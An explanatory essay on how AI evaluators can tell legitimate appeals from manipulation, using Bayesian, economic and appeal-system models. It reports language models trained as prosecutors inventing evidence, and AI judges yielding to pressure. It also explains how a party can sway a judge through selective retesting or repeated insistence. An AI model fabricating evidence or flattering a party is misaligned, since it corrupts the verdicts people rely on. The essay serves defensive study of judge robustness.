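# How an AI evaluator should tell a legitimate appeal from manipulation by the party being judged

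## What counts as an appeal and what counts as manipulation

An AI judge, or AI evaluator, is a language model that gives a verdict or score on someone else's work or conduct. AI judges grade exams, compare chatbots, screen posts for harmful content and produce scores used to train other models. An appeal is a request from the judged party, which may be a person or another model, to change the verdict, along with any reasons given. Some appeals expose real mistakes. An appeal is manipulation if it relies on pressure, false authority or invented evidence, which work as well against a correct verdict as against a wrong one. The judge has to correct its mistakes without rewarding pressure, and it doesn't know in advance which of its verdicts are wrong.

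*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from experts who had already worked out the answers. The team of physicists decided against using an AI judge because the same formula can be written in many equivalent ways, and a language model would have made errors in deciding whether two formulas matched. Instead, they asked for numbers wherever they could and compared them with an answer key. The graders at first marked several correct answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original human solutions. Astra's answer was right in every case where the experts corrected such an error. Its final score, with web search available, was 49 out of 50.

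The graders chose to look again at Astra's marks without an appeal from Astra. An appeal would have been justified, but it would have had to get someone to rework the problem, and no statement from Astra about its own reliability could have done that. But when the team switched off web search, Astra rejected as impossible two problems that it solved with search on. A grader who believed Astra whenever it insisted that the examiners had made a mistake would have been right in some cases and wrong in others.

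Reviewing only the failed answers can only raise a score. This is a common concern about appeals, since few people appeal a verdict in their own favour. The concern is small here because the answers were numbers that an agent could not easily guess, so an agent would rarely have matched a faulty key by accident. This answer key is probably not unusual in having errors. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks and found broken evaluations there too.

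### Who judges, and who can answer back

Setting up an AI judge takes little more than a prompt. The usual method, summarised in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), is to give a language model criteria or a rubric to apply to another model's output. In *PRL-Bench* (2026), a test of physics research skills, GPT-5 scores six other models' final answers and intermediate results against a rubric. AI judges also assess people's work. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), a model proposes marks and feedback, but the instructor remains responsible for the final grade. A student's complaint therefore still reaches a human, though some systems don't keep a human in that role.

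A reward model produces scores that are used to train another model. Its developers first ask people to choose the better response from each of a set of pairs. A language model then learns to predict those choices, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, and can afterwards score responses that no person has seen. The developers then train a second model to produce responses that score highly. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the early recipe used about 10,000 examples to teach a model to follow instructions, about 100,000 prompts to train the reward model, and another 100,000 or so for the last stage. If a reward model scores a bad argument highly, it gets that case wrong, as an ordinary judge might, but it also trains the second model to make more arguments like it.

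Parties being judged have different ways to object. A student can ask for a re-grade, and an author can write a rebuttal to a reviewer. A user whose post a platform has removed can appeal, and European data-protection law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. A model in training usually has no such channel, but it can include a plea for its own correctness in its answer. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of how firmly AI judges hold their verdicts, researchers at Meta observe that most AI judges today give a verdict in a single pass and probably never receive an objection. They expect this to change as judges become part of more interactive systems. Their example is a moderation appeal in which the affected user, or a language model acting for the user, supplies a counterargument and the AI judge reconsiders.

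### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rational persuasion and manipulation for AI outputs. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change what people believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the quality of the person's decision. These definitions were written for human listeners, but they also fit an AI judge fairly well, provided "biases" includes any quirks the model has.

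It is harder to say what the various kinds of manipulation have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the main proposals, and each has counterexamples. Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which happen openly. Defining it as trickery, which induces false beliefs or unsuitable emotions, also leaves out nagging. Defining it as pressure short of coercion leaves out a quiet lie. Appeals to a judge include both trickery, such as an invented citation, and pressure, such as making the same demand for the tenth time.

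Some of the philosophers in the review find the fault in the manipulator's attitude to reasons, which is more useful for judging. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator cares about reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Michael Klenk says the manipulator disregards whether the method reveals any reason to do what the manipulator wants. These accounts suggest testing an appeal by asking whether it would have worked just as well if the verdict had been correct. A student's claim that the answer key has a sign error in its third line fails if the judge looks and finds no error, but her claim that three professors agree with her can sway a judge who is impressed by professors even if the verdict was correct.

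If the judge never checks the answer key, a false report of a sign error succeeds as often as a true one. How far an appeal can be rational persuasion therefore depends on the judge as well as the party being judged.

A standard objection to accounts of this kind is that "reasons" is ambiguous, since it can mean moral or prudential reasons, and reasons as the person sees them or as they really are. The objection is somewhat weaker here because a judge normally has stated criteria, and the reasons that count are those that bear on whether the work meets them. Appeals to feelings can also be legitimate, depending on what the judge has to decide. A student's illness is no evidence that her proof is valid, but it may be an excellent reason to extend a deadline.

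Real appeals also mix legitimate persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while shaming the client's body. An evaluator should apply the test to each part of an appeal separately, since an appeal with one manipulative sentence may also contain a correct proof.

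Another kind of manipulation leaves the judge's beliefs alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Joel Rudinow's example of a man who feigns suicidal intent so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist sees through him, but hospital rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. An AI judge with a generous re-grading policy is open to something similar. A fresh grade may differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the work, so a student could keep asking for new graders until a good mark came up, without making any argument. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a study that used AI to examine students by chat, reports that when a model from another family re-graded the transcripts, its grade matched the original exactly in only 35% of 40 cases, though 80% fell within one grade level. The disagreements were systematic, and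 a consistent way of combining the partial marks removed half of them. Two of the researchers graded ten transcripts themselves and agreed exactly on six.

### Motive, method and being right

People who suspect manipulation tend to run together what the party wants, how it argues, and whether it is right. These come apart.

Motive is the hardest to observe and probably the least useful to a judge. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a well-meaning man manipulates a friend into keeping her own resolution to stay away from an abusive partner. He may even be justified, but he is still manipulating her. With machines, it is unclear what a motive would be. An algorithm that tries many messages and keeps those that change people's behaviour may well settle on tactics that everyone would call manipulative in a human, though it intends nothing in the human sense. Some philosophers deny that manipulation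 needs an intention, some speak of "manipulation-like" influence, and others look for carelessness in the designer. A judge hearing a model's appeal can leave this dispute open, because the test above concerns only the method.

A party can avoid manipulation and still be wrong, because sincere reasoning from incomplete information can lead to a false conclusion. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing about the child's allergy. Astra's two "impossible" problems are another example. Nothing in the paper suggests an attempt to mislead, but the model was wrong.

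Judges are more likely to mishandle the reverse combination, in which a party uses manipulation to defend a correct answer. For example, a student whose answer is correct might invent an endorsement from a famous mathematician because she expects the judge to care more about names than about algebra. Such cases need not be rare. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan notes that people often recommend manipulation to those who cannot act openly to achieve their ends, and Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, suggests reading manipulation by prisoners as a normal response to incarceration. A party that has learned that judges ignore its reasons may turn to pressure even when its case is strong.

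A judge that detects manipulation has learned something about the party's conduct but little about whether the verdict is right. It should disregard the manipulative part and weigh the rest. If nothing is left, the case for the verdict is as strong as it was before. Manipulation is some evidence of a weak case when the party had a fair chance to give reasons and was able to do so, since a party with good reasons would probably have used them. It is much weaker evidence when the party is a model that adds the same insistence to everything it submits. An institution may also want to punish a faked citation to deter the next one, but it can do that without leaving a wrong grade in place.

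### Sycophancy and the two errors

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to, whatever the merits. *FIGS*, a test of sycophancy in long conversations (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), covers both endorsing a user's mistakes and giving unwarranted praise. This tendency is a problem in any assistant and a worse one in a judge. A judge reviewing submissions alone has nobody in particular to please, but an appeal puts it in conversation with the party being judged. Any general tendency to agree then becomes a bias towards that party, which has an interest in the outcome.

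Not every change of mind is sycophantic, though. Pulipaka and colleagues criticise an earlier test, SycEval, for treating any change of answer after a scripted rebuttal as a failure. Their own scoring has one rule against yielding to pressure and another that requires updating on evidence. In their example, a team lead believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the model replies that a missed deadline does not establish intent. If the team lead then asks the model to take her side and offers nothing new, it should hold its position, though it may acknowledge her frustration. If she supports the same request with a verified message in which the colleague admits to sabotage, the model should change its view, and refusing to do so is a failure too.

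A judge under challenge can therefore err by overturning a correct verdict or by upholding a wrong one. The true reversal rate is the share of wrong verdicts that the judge overturns when challenged, and the false reversal rate is the share of correct verdicts that it overturns when challenged. A good judge has a high true reversal rate and a low false reversal rate. *Jagged Judges* calls a change towards the right answer "corrective" and a change away from it "corrupting", and in its experiments most changes under pressure were corrupting.

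Either error is easy to eliminate on its own. Suppose parties challenge 100 pass-or-fail verdicts, of which 80 were correct and 20 wrong. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

| Policy | Wrong verdicts corrected (of 20) | Correct verdicts overturned (of 80) | Verdicts right afterwards (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never give way | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Always give way | 20 | 80 | 20 |
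| Give way half the time, at random | 10 | 40 | 50 |

A judge that never reconsiders makes no false reversals but corrects none of its mistakes. A judge that reverses its verdict whenever asked corrects every mistake but also overturns every correct verdict. A judge that decides by coin toss does each half the time. The two rates are equal in all three rows, at 0%, 100% and 50%, because none of these policies depends on whether the challenge has merit. Making a judge more or less stubborn in general only raises or lowers both rates together.

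Manipulation works equally well whether the verdict was right or wrong, so a judge that responds to it reverses more wrong verdicts but also more correct ones. Checkable evidence, which the judge can test without trusting the party who offers it, can help the judge reverse wrong verdicts more often than correct ones, because a party whose verdict was correct will usually have no real error to point to.

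## What theory says an interested party's argument can prove

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, puts a number on how far an appeal should move a judge. It is simplest with odds. A judge that sees a 20% chance that its verdict was wrong puts the odds of error at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. When the party makes an argument, the judge multiplies those odds by the argument's likelihood ratio:

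odds of error afterwards = odds of error before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the party would make this argument if the verdict was wrong, divided by the probability that it would make the same argument if the verdict was right. An argument that was equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the evaluator's confidence in the verdict. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom calls such news neutral.

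So the judge should ask whether the party could have said the same thing if the verdict had been right. The earlier test for manipulation was whether an appeal would have *worked* just as well against a correct verdict. The two tests are nearly equivalent for a judge that follows Bayes' rule, because an argument that any party could make doesn't change that judge's beliefs.

Suppose an AI judge rejects a bug report because it thinks the program works as intended, and the user who filed the report appeals. Suppose also that 20% of challenged rejections are wrong (all numbers in this example are invented). The user first insists that the bug is real. People tend to stand by their own reports, so perhaps 95% of users with a real bug would insist, and 90% of users without one. The user's insistence therefore multiplies the odds that the rejection is wrong by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The odds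 rise from 0.25 to 0.26, and the probability from 20% to 21%.

Now she sends an input and says the program gives a wrong answer on it. The judge runs it, and the program fails as she described. Perhaps 60% of users with a real bug could supply such an input, compared with 1% of users without one, who might have misread the specification in a way the judge also misses. The ratio is 60, so the odds of error rise to 15 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

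If the judge never runs the test, the ratio falls back to about 1, because anyone can attach a file. Silence is also evidence. On the same numbers, if the user had every chance to send a failing input and sent none, the ratio is 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4, and the probability of error drops from 20% to 9%.

The judge seldom knows these probabilities. The probability for a correct verdict is harder to estimate because it concerns what the party would have said in a different situation. A polished argument from a person used to be some evidence that they had thought about the matter. A language model can write one for either side in seconds, so the ratio for polish alone is now much closer to 1.

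### When hearing challenges raises accuracy

The same reasoning applies to a whole policy of hearing appeals. Let a be the share of challenged verdicts that were already correct, t the true reversal rate and f the false reversal rate. Hearing the challenges corrects a share (1 − a)t of them and spoils a share af. Accuracy rises only if

(1 − a)t > af, which rearranges to a < t/(t + f).

The quantity t/(t + f) is the break-even accuracy. If more than that share of the challenged verdicts were already correct, the judge would do better to refuse all challenges. Equivalently, hearing challenges improves accuracy only when t/f > a/(1 − a), which is Bayes' rule again. The left side is the likelihood ratio of the judge giving way, and the right side is the odds that the verdict was originally correct.

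The table takes the earlier case of 100 challenged verdicts, 80 of them correct.

| True reversal rate | False reversal rate | Break-even accuracy | Verdicts right afterwards (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 86% | 84 |
| 60% | 15% | 80% | 80 |
| 60% | 30% | 67% | 68 |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 74 |

In the last row, the judge corrects nine in ten of its mistakes but still ends up less accurate. The false reversal rate matters more as the original verdicts get better. If 95% of challenged verdicts were correct, t would have to be more than 19 times f, so a judge that corrected 90% of its errors and overturned only 5% of its correct verdicts would become slightly less accurate by listening to challenges. The variable a describes only challenged verdicts, and may differ a good deal from the judge's overall accuracy because parties choose what to challenge.

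The formula assumes binary verdicts, such as pass or fail, where a judge that abandons a wrong verdict must switch to the right one. On a ten-point scale, the judge can move from one wrong mark to another, so t should count only moves to the correct mark. Even then, the formula doesn't account for whether other moves bring the mark closer to the correct one. It also assumes that overturning a correct verdict and leaving a wrong one are equally harmful. If overturning a correct verdict does c times as much harm, the condition becomes a < t/(t + cf). With c = 3, the break-even accuracy in the first row falls from 86% to 67%.

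### Talk that costs nothing

The likelihood ratio that a party's words deserve depends on what the party wants and what it can fake. Frechette (2017) sorts the main economic models of this by whether the receiver can verify a message and whether the sender can commit in advance to a rule for sending messages. In "cheap talk", neither is possible. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver cannot check it.

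When a party wants a reversal regardless of the merits, its cheap talk (claims it could make whether or not they were true) can prove nothing. If some wording made a reversal more likely, deserving and undeserving parties would both use it. Its likelihood ratio would then be 1, and a judge that understood this would stop responding to it. Sincerity does not help a deserving party, because undeserving parties can copy whatever it says.

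Cheap talk can carry some information when the two sides' interests overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows the value of some quantity and a receiver whose action affects them both. It shows that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several bands the value lies in.

Suppose, for example, that a student knows what mark her essay deserves, and that to the judge every mark from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The judge wants to award the true mark. She wants ten marks more than that but no more, perhaps because an absurd mark would embarrass her. If the judge simply believed her, she would add ten to every report. But she can credibly say whether her mark is above or below 30. The judge then awards the middle of the band, which is 15 or 65. A student who deserves exactly 30 would like 40, which is 25 away from both,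 so she is indifferent. Students who deserve less prefer 15 and students who deserve more prefer 65, so nobody gains by lying. With a gap of ten marks, no set of three or more bands has this property. If she wanted 25 or more extra marks, even two bands would not work, and the judge would learn nothing from her report. This fits Crawford and Sobel's general result that communication is, in a certain sense, more informative when preferences are closer.

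A judge that dismisses all unverifiable statements therefore goes too far. A co-author who mostly wants the paper to be right may be worth listening to even when the judge can't check what she says. But a party appealing a fail usually just wants a pass, and in that case dismissing its unverifiable statements is the better approach.

Penalties for lying change this. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2009) models a sender who is penalized for reports far from the truth. If undeserving parties lose more by making a claim falsely than deserving parties lose by making it truthfully, fewer undeserving parties will make it, and the claim's likelihood ratio rises even when the judge does not check it. This is another reason for an institution to punish a faked citation separately from the grade.

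### Evidence a party can hide but not forge

In disclosure models, the party has hard evidence that it can show or withhold but can't falsify. Milgrom and another economist, Sanford Grossman, showed at about the same time that if the judge is sceptical enough, the party reveals everything, including facts that hurt its case.

Suppose a judge wants to know how many of ten checks a submitted program passed. Every number from 0 to 10 is equally likely, and the party holds a certified record of the result.

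1. The judge starts by assuming that a party which shows no record is average, with 5 passes. Parties with 6 or more then do better by showing their records.
2. The judge realises that silent parties have between 0 and 5 passes, and lowers its estimate for them to 2.5. Now parties with 3, 4 or 5 want to show theirs.
3. Silence now means 0, 1 or 2 passes, with an average of 1, so parties with 2 come forward.
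4. Only 0 and 1 remain, with an average of 0.5. Parties with 1 pass come forward too, and silence means 0.

Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom's own, shorter proof doesn't need the steps. His example is a salesman whose reports about a product may be vague but never false. The salesman could always tell the whole truth, so he will only choose a report that leaves the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as the whole truth would. But a rational buyer's opinions are right on average, which they couldn't be if they were sometimes too high and never too low. So the salesman's report must leave the buyer with the same opinion as full disclosure would.

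Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". It would suit an AI judge well, since the judge could leave the party to find all the evidence, but it works only under strong assumptions. The judge has to know what the party wants, and the party has to be able to show evidence without effort or expense. The judge must also be able to detect concealment, which in Milgrom's model means that it can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

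That last assumption fails whenever an honest party might have no evidence to show. In the bug-report example, 40% of users with a real bug could not supply a failing input, so silence lowered the probability of error only from 20% to 9%. Treating silence as proof of a correct verdict would hurt parties who have a good case but lack the skill, time or access to document it. A judge should therefore count silence against a party only to the extent that a deserving party would have had evidence to show. Silence becomes more informative if the judge says in advance what evidence it wants and gives the party time to find it.

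Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k facts out of N. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports his k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. A judge with a length limit on appeals could reason the same way. If a party may cite three test results out of twenty and its third best is mediocre, the other seventeen are probably mediocre or worse. To draw this inference, the judge needs to know there were twenty. Three excellent results mean much less if the party had ten thousand to pick from, and a model that generates and discards drafts can easily have that many.

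*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) also examines how much knowledge and sophistication the judge needs. A sophisticated judge who knows the relevant variables and the party's preferences may not need a second party to find the truth. For a judge without those advantages, competition between parties is not enough in general.

### Choosing what to investigate

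In disclosure models the evidence already exists, but a party often decides which evidence will exist by choosing which tests to run or which experts to ask. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a party can gain from this choice even if the judge reasons perfectly and the party reports every result truthfully.

Their example is a prosecutor before a human judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers both errors equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He designs the investigation and must by law report its full outcome. With no investigation the judge always acquits, and with a perfect one she convicts 30% of defendants.

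The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that is deliberately blunt. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and when the defendant is innocent it points to guilt with probability 3/7 and to innocence with probability 4/7. For 100 defendants this gives:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

Sixty defendants get a report that points to guilt. Half of them are guilty, so the judge's belief in each one's guilt is exactly 50%, which leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when indifferent, so she convicts all 60. A slightly more accurate investigation would remove her indifference and lose the prosecutor almost no convictions. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to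 get convictions, but she is still right to convict each of the 60 given the report.

The method works because Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average to her prior. Her belief is 50% in 60 cases and 0% in 40, which averages to the 30% she started with. The prosecutor can choose any distribution of beliefs with that average. He confines the exonerating reports to 40 cases the judge would have acquitted anyway, and makes the incriminating reports just strong enough to convict. An incriminating report has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ (3/7), or 7/3, which is exactly enough to raise odds of 3 to 7 to even.

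The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She would be right in 70 cases out of 100 if she acquitted everybody. With the investigation, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 she acquits, which is also 70. In the terms used above, acquittal is the original verdict, a is 70%, the true reversal rate is 100% and the false reversal rate is 3/7. The break-even accuracy is then 1/(1 + 3/7), or 70%, so the prosecutor has pushed the judge exactly to the point where listening no longer improves her accuracy.

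The prosecutor's advantage depends on the cutoff for conviction. If the sentence were proportional to the probability of guilt, the average sentence would be the same whatever he investigated. The party being judged therefore gains less from choosing its evidence when an AI judge reports a probability instead of a pass or fail, provided nobody later applies a sharp cutoff to that probability.

A stricter standard of proof also reduces the prosecutor's gain from persuasion, but doesn't remove it. If the judge convicted only at 90% certainty, the prosecutor could get just over three innocent defendants convicted along with the 30 guilty ones. Robertson points out that wrongful convictions weigh more heavily on people than wrongful acquittals, which the original example leaves out. He finds that the prosecutor still benefits from persuasion when the judge is extremely loss-averse, as long as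 the prosecutor does not underestimate her loss aversion.

The example assumes that the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor investigated. Kamenica and Gentzkow give some real examples that come close to this. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the party can withhold results without changing the outcome, as long as the judge knows which investigation it chose and can verify what it reports.

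An AI judge hearing an appeal often lacks this knowledge, and then the party can gain much more. Suppose faulty code passes an unreliable test 10% of the time, while sound code always passes. If the party runs the test once and reports a pass, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favor of sound code. But if the party privately runs the test up to ten times and reports the first pass, faulty code gets a pass 65% of the time and the ratio is only about 1.5. The report is true in both cases. A judge that can't see how many times the party tried should either run the test itself or assume many tries.

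The theory gives the judge one useful check on itself. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can do no better with any other form of communication than by choosing the investigation, so their result limits what any argument can achieve. If a judge reverses only when a verdict is at least as likely to be wrong as right, at least half of its reversals must correct real errors. If 20 of 100 challenged verdicts were wrong, that judge can reverse at most 40. A judge that reverses 60 is either badly mistaken about how often it errs or responding to something other than evidence.

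### When the judge can check only part of the case

A judge may be able to verify any single claim but not all of them. In two papers, the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein look for the rules that minimise mistakes under this limit. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) lets a speaker say anything about two facts, of which the listener can check only one.

Some error is unavoidable when the judge can check only part of a claim. Suppose an employer wants to hire a worker who did well in both of her previous jobs, but has time to interview only one former employer. Ann did well in both jobs, Beth only in the first and Carol only in the second, but all three claim to have done well in both. If he asks about the first job, he wrongly accepts Beth. If he asks about the second, he wrongly accepts Carol. If he rejects the claim without asking, he wrongly rejects Ann. Whatever probability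 he assigns to each response, the probabilities of error for the three applicants add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle and use it to show when a rule cannot be improved.

A good rule can still reduce error considerably. In one of their examples, each fact is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the request is justified if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The numbers could be the scores for the two parts of a student's essay, with a judge who has time to read only one part properly. A judge that ignores the student, reads the first part and passes the essay if that part scores at least 1/2 is wrong a quarter of the time. If the student chooses which part the judge reads, and the judge requires a score of at least 2/3, the error falls to a sixth, the lowest any rule can achieve. The bar has to be higher because the student will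 pick her better part. If it stayed at 1/2, the judge would be wrong a quarter of the time, the same as when it ignored her.

In other cases the judge should choose at random what to check. Suppose a lawyer argues that the court should release his client because two witnesses contradict each other, but the judge can investigate only one witness. Each testimony can take three forms, and all nine combinations are equally likely, so the judge can't tell from one testimony whether the two conflict. Under the best rule, the lawyer must state what both witnesses said. The judge then checks one testimony at random and grants the request if the lawyer described it correctly. If the testimonies conflict, the lawyer can describe both truthfully and always succeeds. If they agree, he has to misdescribe one of them, and the check exposes him half the time. The testimonies agree in three of the nine combinations,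 so the judge makes the wrong decision one time in six, or about 17%. Any rule without the random choice gets at least two of the nine combinations wrong, or about 22%.

The rule relies on the lawyer giving a complete account before he knows which part the judge will check. An AI judge could ask the same of a party making an appeal. Glazer and Rubinstein also show that the judge can follow the best rule without committing to it in advance, because once it has heard the claim, and given how speakers behave under the rule, no other response would serve it better.

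Glazer and Rubinstein's earlier paper, *Debates and Decisions* (2001), deals with selective argument. In its model, five facts each favour one side or the other, giving 32 possible combinations, and the listener wants to side with the majority. A speaker may present two facts and can't lie about them. If any two favourable facts are enough to persuade the listener, the speaker wins when he should lose in the 10 combinations where exactly two facts favour him.

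The listener can cut the 10 mistakes to 4 by sorting the facts into two groups in advance, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and accepting only two facts from the same group. A speaker with three or more favourable facts always has two in the same group, so the listener never rejects a good case. A speaker with exactly two favourable facts should lose, and wins only if they are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. A speaker who offers facts 1 and 4 loses, although both are true and favour him, because the listener infers that he had no pair from the same group.

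If the speaker presents one fact and an opponent may then answer with one, the best rule makes only 3 mistakes. Under this rule, only certain facts count as an answer to a given argument, and failing to produce one amounts to an admission. Glazer and Rubinstein think people already reason a little like this. They asked 38 students to rebut evidence that education had worsened in Bangkok, using equally good evidence from one of four other capitals. Half chose Manila, the nearest, and no more than 21% chose any other city. The samples were small, and Glazer and Rubinstein ask for more research. They also doubt that people could use the best rule, because ordinary language has no simple way to state it. A published rubric for an AI judge could state such a rule, but parties with two true and favourable facts might well find it unjust.

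### Judges who reason badly and arguments too long to check

All of these models assume a judge that applies Bayes' rule correctly and allows for the party's motives. Some evidence suggests that language models come close enough to this for the theory to be useful. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models play both sender and receiver in conversations about disputed claims. Forty-five people assessed 149 transcripts in which a small Llama model was the receiver, and they generally found that it changed its beliefs in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. The theory needs more than this, because a judge can respond sensibly to each argument and still fail to allow for the party having selected them. Cheng and You accept that realistic persuasion may depart from the theoretical model's assumptions.

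Small errors in a judge's likelihood ratios can compound. The tenth repetition of a demand has a ratio of about 1, because a party that has insisted nine times will insist again whether or not it is right. If the judge mistakenly gives each repetition a ratio of 1.5, ten repetitions multiply the odds of error by 58, nearly as much as the failing test case does, and raise the probability of error from 20% to 94%. A party that reuses whichever appeals succeed will tend to find the ones the judge overrates most.

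Disclosure models also assume that parties cannot forge evidence, but real parties do. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act as prosecutors in cases from historical London trials, rewarding them for raising a juror model's belief in the defendant's guilt. The prosecutors were supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence. When the juror began with a low belief in guilt, they invented about one claim per case before training and more than six afterwards. A judge facing such a party has to treat an unchecked exhibit as cheap talk, even if it looks like evidence.

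In the models, the judge can verify a fact completely, but a proof or a legal brief may have hundreds of steps, each easy to check but too many to check in full. Suppose a party appealing a wrong verdict submits a sound argument of 200 steps, and a party appealing a correct one submits an argument of the same length with a single false step, which could be anywhere. A judge that checks ten steps at random misses the false one 95% of the time. Passing this check therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which makes it no better as evidence than insistence.

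## How human appeal systems work and what their records show

Courts, exam boards and online platforms have long set rules on who may challenge a decision, on what grounds and at what price. These rules affect accuracy because they influence which verdicts people challenge. The break-even formula treats the share of challenged verdicts that were already correct as fixed, but an appeal system can raise or lower that share.

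### Why appeals can find errors

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) gives the standard account of appeals. Losing parties often know something about whether the decision against them was a mistake, and an appeals process uses that knowledge. If wronged parties appeal more often than others, the higher court can review a small set of cases that contains many of the errors. Shavell argues that this may reduce mistakes more cheaply than improving every trial. His account also explains why legal systems let the losing party start an appeal instead of having the higher court pick cases itself.

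Suppose again that 80 of 100 adverse verdicts are correct and 20 are wrong. If appealing takes money or effort, suppose 60% of the wronged parties appeal but only 10% of the rightly judged ones (the numbers are invented). The judge then hears 12 appeals against wrong verdicts and 8 against correct ones. If appealing takes neither and everyone appeals, the judge hears all 100. The last column shows the results if the judge overturns 60% of the wrong verdicts appealed and 30% of the correct ones.

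| | Wrong verdicts appealed | Correct verdicts appealed | Share of appealed verdicts already correct | Verdicts right afterwards (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appealing has a price | 12 | 8 | 40% | 85 |
| Appealing is free | 20 | 80 | 80% | 68 |

The judge is equally good in both rows, with a break-even accuracy of 67%. Its rulings raise the number of correct verdicts above the original 80 when there is a price on appeals, but lower it otherwise. The price also keeps eight wronged parties from getting a hearing.

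Appealing usually takes an AI party no effort. A model can object to every low score it receives, and a person with an AI assistant can produce a fluent appeal in less time than it takes to read the verdict. Unless something else deters them, this ease of appealing moves the judge from the first row of the table to the second.

In the first row, wronged parties are six times as likely to appeal as other parties, so the decision to appeal raises the probability of error from 20% to 60% before the judge reads the appeal. Edward Schwartz criticised Shavell in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* for assuming that appeal judges ignore this evidence. Shavell answered in his *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996) that the teachers of civil procedure he asked thought it would be unseemly for a judge to cite the fact that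 a party appealed as a reason for reversing. Doing so might even be an error that a higher court would correct.

The same restraint also has a practical reason. If a judge reversed more readily just because someone had appealed, undeserving parties would gain more from appealing, more of them would appeal, and an appeal would stop being evidence of error.

### Putting a price on appeals

Shavell's reply also states the condition under which a price separates the two groups perfectly. Call the value of an appeal Rc to a party who suffered an error and Rn to a party who did not, and let c be the cost of appealing. If

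Rc > c > Rn,

then parties appeal if and only if there was an error. If appeals are so cheap that everyone brings them, a fee can lift the cost into the gap between Rn and Rc. If they are so expensive that nobody does, a subsidy can lower it.

Suppose that a pass is worth £100 to a student, and that the judge again overturns 60% of wrong fails and 30% of correct ones. An appeal is then worth £60 to a student who deserved to pass and £30 to one who did not, so a fee between £30 and £60 would deter only the undeserving student. But if the judge grants half of all appeals regardless of merit, an appeal is worth £50 to both students, and no fee can deter one without deterring the other. A fee therefore helps only if the judge has some ability to tell good appeals from bad ones.

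The condition also requires that parties know which group they are in and value a reversal about equally. Shavell's 1995 article covers departures from both assumptions. A student with a scholarship at stake might value a pass at £1,000 and pay £60 for an appeal that will probably fail, while a poor student with a good case might not have £60. Parties can also misjudge their chances. *The Economics of Appeals* (Hylton and Kim, 2026) models litigants' decisions to appeal and finds that appeal courts do little to correct errors if the parties are pessimistic enough. In the model, the stakes created by the trial judgment also make plaintiffs reluctant to appeal and defendants too eager, whatever the merits.

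Appealing to a real court often costs the appellant too little. Shavell (2010) points out in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* that appellants do not pay the costs of the court or of the other side, so they are tempted to appeal too often. Litigants in the United States bring hundreds of thousands of appeals a year, and about three-quarters fail.

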